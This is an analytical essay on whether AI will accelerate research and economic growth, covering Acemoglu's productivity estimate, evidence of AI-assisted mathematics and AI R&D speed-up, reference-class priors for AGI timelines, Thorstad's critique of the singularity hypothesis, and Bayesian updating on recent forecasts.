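### Acemoglu's low estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. His method was to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. He took 19.9 percent of tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that businesses could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. AI would reduce labour costs in these tasks by about 27 percent, which amounts to 14.4 percent of their total cost. The result is

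0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066.

Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 percent because the early experiments had studied tasks that were unusually easy for AI to learn.

Later estimates suggest that Acemoglu was too pessimistic, though perhaps not by much so far. Jason Furman roughly estimates that AI has contributed half a percentage point in total since 2019, which is already three-quarters of Acemoglu's figure for a decade. The highest estimate by Bick and his colleagues, 1.3 percent in two and a half years, is twice Acemoglu's figure. Both estimates are for output per hour rather than TFP, so the comparison is approximate. A defender of Acemoglu could also point out that even 1.3 percent is only about half a percentage point a year.

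The experiments behind his estimate of cost savings used much weaker AI than today's. But under his method, better AI doesn't change the conclusion much. If businesses could automate three times as many tasks and save twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4 percent over ten years, or 0.4 percent a year.

The larger objection to Acemoglu's method is that adding up savings on existing tasks can't show what happens if AI invents a new industry or builds more machines like itself. Trammell and Korinek note that Acemoglu and many other economists have studied AI's effects on production much more than its effects on research. Acemoglu's estimate was a reasonable forecast for tools used in existing jobs, but it provides little evidence about AI that automates research or most physical work.

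### How AI changed research in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can supply ideas comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A few months earlier, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) had counted three AI solutions to problems on well-known lists, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. Cunningham and Rush considered the evidence of acceleration weak then, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it much stronger.

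These results contradict the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They don't show that all research will speed up equally, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. Cunningham and Rush found an even sharper acceleration in discoveries of software security flaws. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026.

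By contrast, Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithmic efficiency on any of seven measures, including the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. Computers can easily check these results too, so ease of checking isn't enough to explain where AI helps most. Other possible explanations are that people spent more money searching for security flaws, or that AI companies are keeping their best algorithms secret.

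More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. On one large website for research papers, the number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, nearly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analyzed data from the same site up to June and found that papers didn't seem to contain more results than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because teams had grown. Brand suggested that the biggest effect of language models on open academic research so far might be more research about language models.

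AI can also help by saving scientists time, even if it makes no discoveries itself. If it saved every scientist seven hours in a 45-hour week, and they spent all of that time on research, they could do about 18 percent more work. With *λ* = 1, that would raise growth in technology from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent a year, which is useful but far smaller than the effect of a tenfold increase in researchers.

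If AI produced hypotheses faster than laboratories could test them, testing would limit the pace of research. But a longer list of hypotheses can still be valuable if AI helps scientists choose from it. A laboratory that can run 10 experiments a year should learn more from testing the best 10 of 100 ideas than the best 10 of 12, if it can tell which are best.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

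Progress in AI research matters especially because it could lead to better AI researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method that would match a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, which had never seen the human method, achieved at most 15 percent of its improvement, even after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

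This is strong evidence that the AI systems they tested could not replace a whole research team. AI could still contribute more than 15 percent of what researchers do, because people can choose the promising ideas and leave the programming to AI. The test also used only one human invention for comparison, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

Data from OpenAI look more like acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training teaches it specific skills. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual,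 the average probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17 percent a year in the second.

AI may have caused some of this change, but *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of human research and unused computing power took effect almost at once. If so, the average over the whole period, a little under 0.05 a year, would be a better guide to the pace of research than the rate since February.

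Loss is also an incomplete measure of AI's abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, and that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A sudden fall in loss is therefore not the same as a sevenfold acceleration in AI's abilities.

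The evaluator METR studied the process more directly at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) says METR found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was the main reason. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check how much AI contributed.

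Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share was less than half, instead of METR's 80 percent, because a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten but computing power stayed the same, progress would be only 3.5 times as fast. Making progress ten times as fast through labour alone would require about 66 times as much labour. This is the weak-link argument applied to AI itself. The exact numbers depend on a formula nobody has tested at such extremes.

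Davidson notes that growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training did not speed up. He concludes that the faster progress counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power. A bottleneck could still appear later, when progress is several times as fast as today. He now thinks it more likely that automated AI research would keep accelerating, but still believes it could go either way.

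### Faster science without explosive growth

AI could transform science without causing explosive growth in output, or the reverse. Suppose AI raised the growth rate of technology from 1 to 3 percent a year. As investment in machines rose in response, output per person might grow by 4.5 percent a year instead of 1.5, still far below the 30 percent associated with explosive growth. After 50 years, people would be about nine times as rich as today instead of about twice as rich.

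That could still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. British output per person grew by only about 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year in the late eighteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution began. AI that found cures for most diseases or a cheap new source of energy could change the world as much as steam power did, even if building the hospitals and power stations took decades. Conversely, robots that could build more robots might make output grow explosively using designs that engineers already have.

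The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for a transformation of some parts of science than for explosive growth. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and found many more software flaws. But slow experiments limit progress in many other fields, and most economic output depends on physical work that AI hasn't yet taken over.

Economic statistics show no sign of explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek used data up to 2025 to check whether machines were starting to replace workers across the whole economy. Growth wasn't rising, computers' share of investment in machines wasn't rising rapidly, and any increase in the share of income going to owners of capital was modest. They point out that an acceleration led by AI research could begin with little warning in these statistics. The lack of warning therefore doesn't refute the theory, but support for the theory has to come from evidence about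 research and robots.

Past stagnation should lower our expectations of AI's impact most if AI speeds up research while people still do most other work, because slow experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would then offset much of the gain. It should lower them much less if AI can also run factories and build more machines, because growth would then not depend on the supply of human researchers or on ideas staying easy to find.

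## How much should long-run models count against direct evidence about AI?

How much past stagnation should lower our expectations of AI depends on whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to be grouped with them. People often approach such questions by choosing a reference class, which is a set of similar cases. They use its record to estimate a starting probability, or prior, before looking at the details of the new case. For example, most start-ups fail, so a new one probably will too, even if its plan sounds good.

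### Which cases is AI like?

AI fits several reference classes, which imply very different forecasts. For the risk that our civilisation will collapse before it builds advanced AI, the comparison is with empires. Their average lifespan implies a 37 percent chance of collapse within a century, but only 7 percent within 15 years. If AI is like electricity or computers, it will spread through the whole economy while growth in rich countries stays near 2 percent a year, as it did with those technologies. If AI is like farming or industry, it could multiply the growth rate. Two such jumps in 12,000 years imply about a 1.7 percent chance of another per century, or 42 percent if we count doublings of output instead of years.

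Experts' forecasts are spread across these classes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale of past technologies and events. On average, AI experts gave a 35 percent chance to the level of electricity, 24 percent to the level of agriculture and 11 percent to the level of the rise of humans. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave almost the same answers. Nine months earlier, the superforecasters' most common first choice had been a "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards.

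In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) group AI with earlier technologies, though they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

The same problem arises with a single series of data. Karnofsky charts the growth of the world economy from 1950 and again from 5000 BCE. The first chart suggests steady growth and the second suggests acceleration. Davidson's growth report for Open Philanthropy suggests a sensible compromise, relying more on recent data for the near future and more on the long series for the distant future.

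The members of a good reference class share the cause that matters for the question. AI that only helps scientists belongs with electricity and computers, while AI that replaces them is closer to farming, which led to more people and so to more ideas. We can tell which kind of AI we have only by looking at what it does, so we need direct evidence even to choose the reference class.

### The burden of proof

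In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky thinks that people who find forecasts of transformative AI too wild to believe usually have a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely. That view gives them a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

We can measure this burden with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by eight. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to raise several priors to Karnofsky's estimates. The last two priors come from Davidson's work on failed attempts to build AI.

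| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Evidence must multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the most important century, if any past or future century could be | 1 in 100,000 | At least 15% | 17,600 |
| The same, given how recent civilisation is | 1 in 1,000 | At least 15% | 176 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | 1.3 |

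The first prior treats all centuries as equal, from up to five million years in the past to equally far in the future. Karnofsky replies that for most of that past there were few people and little technical progress, and that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. If humanity has a 10 percent chance of founding a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next hundred centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one.

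The choice of claim matters as much as the choice of prior. For this to be the most important century, AI would have to be not only transformative but also the main force in world events, and then shape the galaxy for billions of years. Someone could reject those further claims and still expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, so the huge numbers in the first two rows don't count against transformative AI itself.

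Karnofsky also answers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. According to a review he cites, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts expected it soon. The boom of the early 1980s centred on commercial programs for narrow tasks. That leaves one main wave of failed forecasts, which is too little evidence to discredit every later forecast. He takes the lack of economic acceleration more seriously, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

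### Learning from failed attempts

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human at no greater cost.

He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events whose probability is unknown. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 failed years. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

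By the same rule, a small class of past cases is only weak evidence. If electricity, the petrol engine and the computer were the only comparable inventions, and none caused explosive growth, the next one would still have a 1 in 5 chance of doing so.

Laplace's rule has a serious flaw here, because it implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson replaced that 50 percent with a lower figure, 1/*N*. In his simplest version, the chance of success in the next *m* years is then

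*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

He looked for a reasonable *N* in several reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5–12% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

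Davidson trusted the first class most and the conjectures least. He favoured a first-year chance of about 1/300, which gives 4 percent by 2036. Counting growth in researchers or computing power instead of years raised the figure, because both were growing fast. He combined the methods and settled on 8 percent by 2036 (with a range of 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100.

The date when serious attempts began has only a small effect on the estimate if each year is weighted by technological progress. With Davidson's weighting, moving that date back to 5000 BCE lowers the 4 percent to about 3 percent. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.2 percent, even though technology advanced very slowly in ancient times.

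His most useful result is that past failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it is far off. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the first year, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. The belief that AGI is centuries away must therefore rest on something other than the failures so far.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a probability. Davidson's answer is that the trials needn't be real. The formula describes uncertainty about how much total effort AGI requires, and other ways of describing that uncertainty give similar results. That deals with the mathematics, but choosing *N* is still largely a matter of judgement.

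The method's bigger limitation is that it deliberately leaves out what AI can do. If *N* is 300, six more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2026, would lower the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, even though AI improved enormously in those years. The method was a reasonable starting point in 2021, and Davidson meant others to update it. One of his reference classes is now out of date, because the rate at which people used to settle conjectures is a poor guide to a world in which AI settles them.

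### Thorstad on runaway intelligence

The singularity hypothesis, a popular forecast, holds that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, first released in 2022, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a careful case that the hypothesis has not met its burden of proof. He thinks a claim this extreme has a low prior and needs very strong evidence.

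He adds four reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Physical limits on energy and transistor size also constrain growth. Finally, intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

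Thorstad then argues that the hypothesis's main defenders don't overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionally better machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than other people but helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Bostrom assumed that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, but the research effort behind chips rose 18-fold.

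These are good objections to the defenders' arguments, but the chip figures are weaker evidence against self-improvement than Thorstad suggests. While research effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. If machines had been doing the research, they could have supplied the extra effort even if their total research ability grew only as the fifth root of the transistor count, doubling with each 32-fold increase. Intelligence could therefore lag far behind hardware without slowing progress. But chip designers also drew on discoveries from other fields, so the true requirement may be higher.

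Whether gains look linear also depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

*Rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a philosopher, replies to sceptics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Part of the dispute is whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. A critic objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, while science depends on disagreement between people. One of the paper's authors answered that copies can work on different problems and learn different things, and that a company hiring more people eventually has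 to accept weaker candidates, a problem copying avoids. Both the objection and the reply seem right. If research output rose with the number of copies to the power of 3/4, ten times as many copies would produce 5.6 times as much research, which is less than proportional but still a large increase.

Thorstad's argument matters less for transformative AI than his paper's title might suggest, because a large workforce of machines no cleverer than people could transform the world without runaway growth in intelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and says weaker economic claims deserve separate consideration.

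### How much should AI progress change our minds?

Bayes' rule can combine the long-run models with direct evidence. Each model's updated weight is its starting weight times its likelihood (the probability of what actually happened under that model), divided by the sum of these products for all the models.

The evidence is that, in late 2026, AI solves famous mathematical problems and completes software tasks that take experts hours. Suppose that, seen from 2020, this had a 5 percent chance if innovation was already stagnating, 10 percent under business as usual and 30 percent if the world was heading for acceleration. A civilisation can advance for centuries before it falls, so recurrence makes no prediction about 2026, and its likelihood is the weighted average of the other three. All these numbers are invented, and the example treats the four models as mutually exclusive even though they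 can overlap.

| Starting view | Stagnation | Recurrence | Business as usual | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 25% → 8% | 25% → 25% | 25% → 17% | 25% → 50% |
| Sceptical | 40% → 23% | 20% → 20% | 35% → 40% | 5% → 17% |
| Extremely sceptical | 40% → 27% | 20% → 20% | 39.9% → 53% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| Expecting acceleration | 10% → 2% | 10% → 10% | 30% → 15% | 50% → 73% |

Acceleration becomes six times as likely relative to stagnation whatever the starting view, but which model ends up most probable depends on that starting view. The extreme sceptic, who began by giving acceleration a probability of 0.1 percent, has updated correctly and still gives it less than half a percent. An opponent would therefore have to dispute the original 0.1 percent, which brings the argument back to reference classes.

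The likelihoods matter too. If they were 15, 20 and 30 percent, the undecided person would end with 35 percent on acceleration instead of 50. Much the same improvements in AI lie behind progress in mathematics, programming and sales, so it would be a mistake to count each field as separate evidence and multiply the odds by six three times, for a total factor of 216.

The weight on recurrence never changes, because a model that makes no predictions about a period can't gain or lose support from what happens in it. The same is true of some kinds of stagnation. AI progress counts against the view that invention has already stopped, but it hardly tests the prediction that a shrinking population will end growth after 2100. However, a theory that makes no predictions about the next twenty years also gives no reason to doubt a forecast that AI will arrive within them.

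### How forecasts have fared

It is hard to remember how unlikely an event seemed before it happened, so recorded forecasts are a useful check on invented likelihoods. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
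| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
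| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most on the two tests in the table but still far too cautious. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and often guessed halfway between. That is a normal way to use a reference class, but in this case it led him to underestimate progress.

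Eighteen months is a short record, though, and the questions are not independent, since a single period of fast progress would make cautious forecasters wrong on nearly all of them. The record shows that forecasters underestimated what AI could soon do, but we can't tell from it how wrong they are about 2050. Most of them also expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right.

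Forecasters have since come to expect faster progress, but they still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 its median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying these gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. The survey required AGI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts also gave a 35 percent chance that AI would match or exceed agriculture's impact by 2040. Some of the gap between the 20 and 35 percent figures may come from comparing medians with averages, but many experts probably think AI could transform society before it meets the survey's strict definition of AGI.

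The forecasters of the AI Futures Project are at the other extreme. In April 2026, they brought forward their forecasts for automated programming by about a year or more because coding agents had improved faster than they expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By November, they expected AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Such a system could arrive well before AI mastered every office job, so the forecasts are not direct opposites. But a gap of more than 20 years also reflects disagreement about how far AI research can speed itself up. The November forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate of AI's contribution at one company, so it is less secure than the record of past progress.

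### Why benchmarks and revenue leave growth open

Success on tests shows what AI can do when somebody has set a clear task and can check the answer. Economic growth also depends on work that is hard to check and on machines, buildings and energy that take time to supply. Tests are therefore much better evidence about when capable AI will arrive than about how far it will raise output.

Revenue is closer to the real economy, because customers have to think AI is worth paying for. But 100 billion dollars a year is less than a tenth of one percent of world output, and part of it replaces spending on other software and services. To raise world growth by one percentage point, AI would have to add more than a trillion dollars of output in a year, and slightly more than that the next year. Revenue can also understate AI's value. If a firm pays 10 dollars for a translation that used to cost 100,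 only the 10 dollars count as AI revenue, but the firm can spend the 90 dollars it saves on something else.

Even a real surge in growth wouldn't immediately show which long-run model was right. If AI took over research but people still made most goods, the surge could fade over a few decades. In its first few years, AI test scores and sales figures might look the same as they would at the start of a lasting acceleration.
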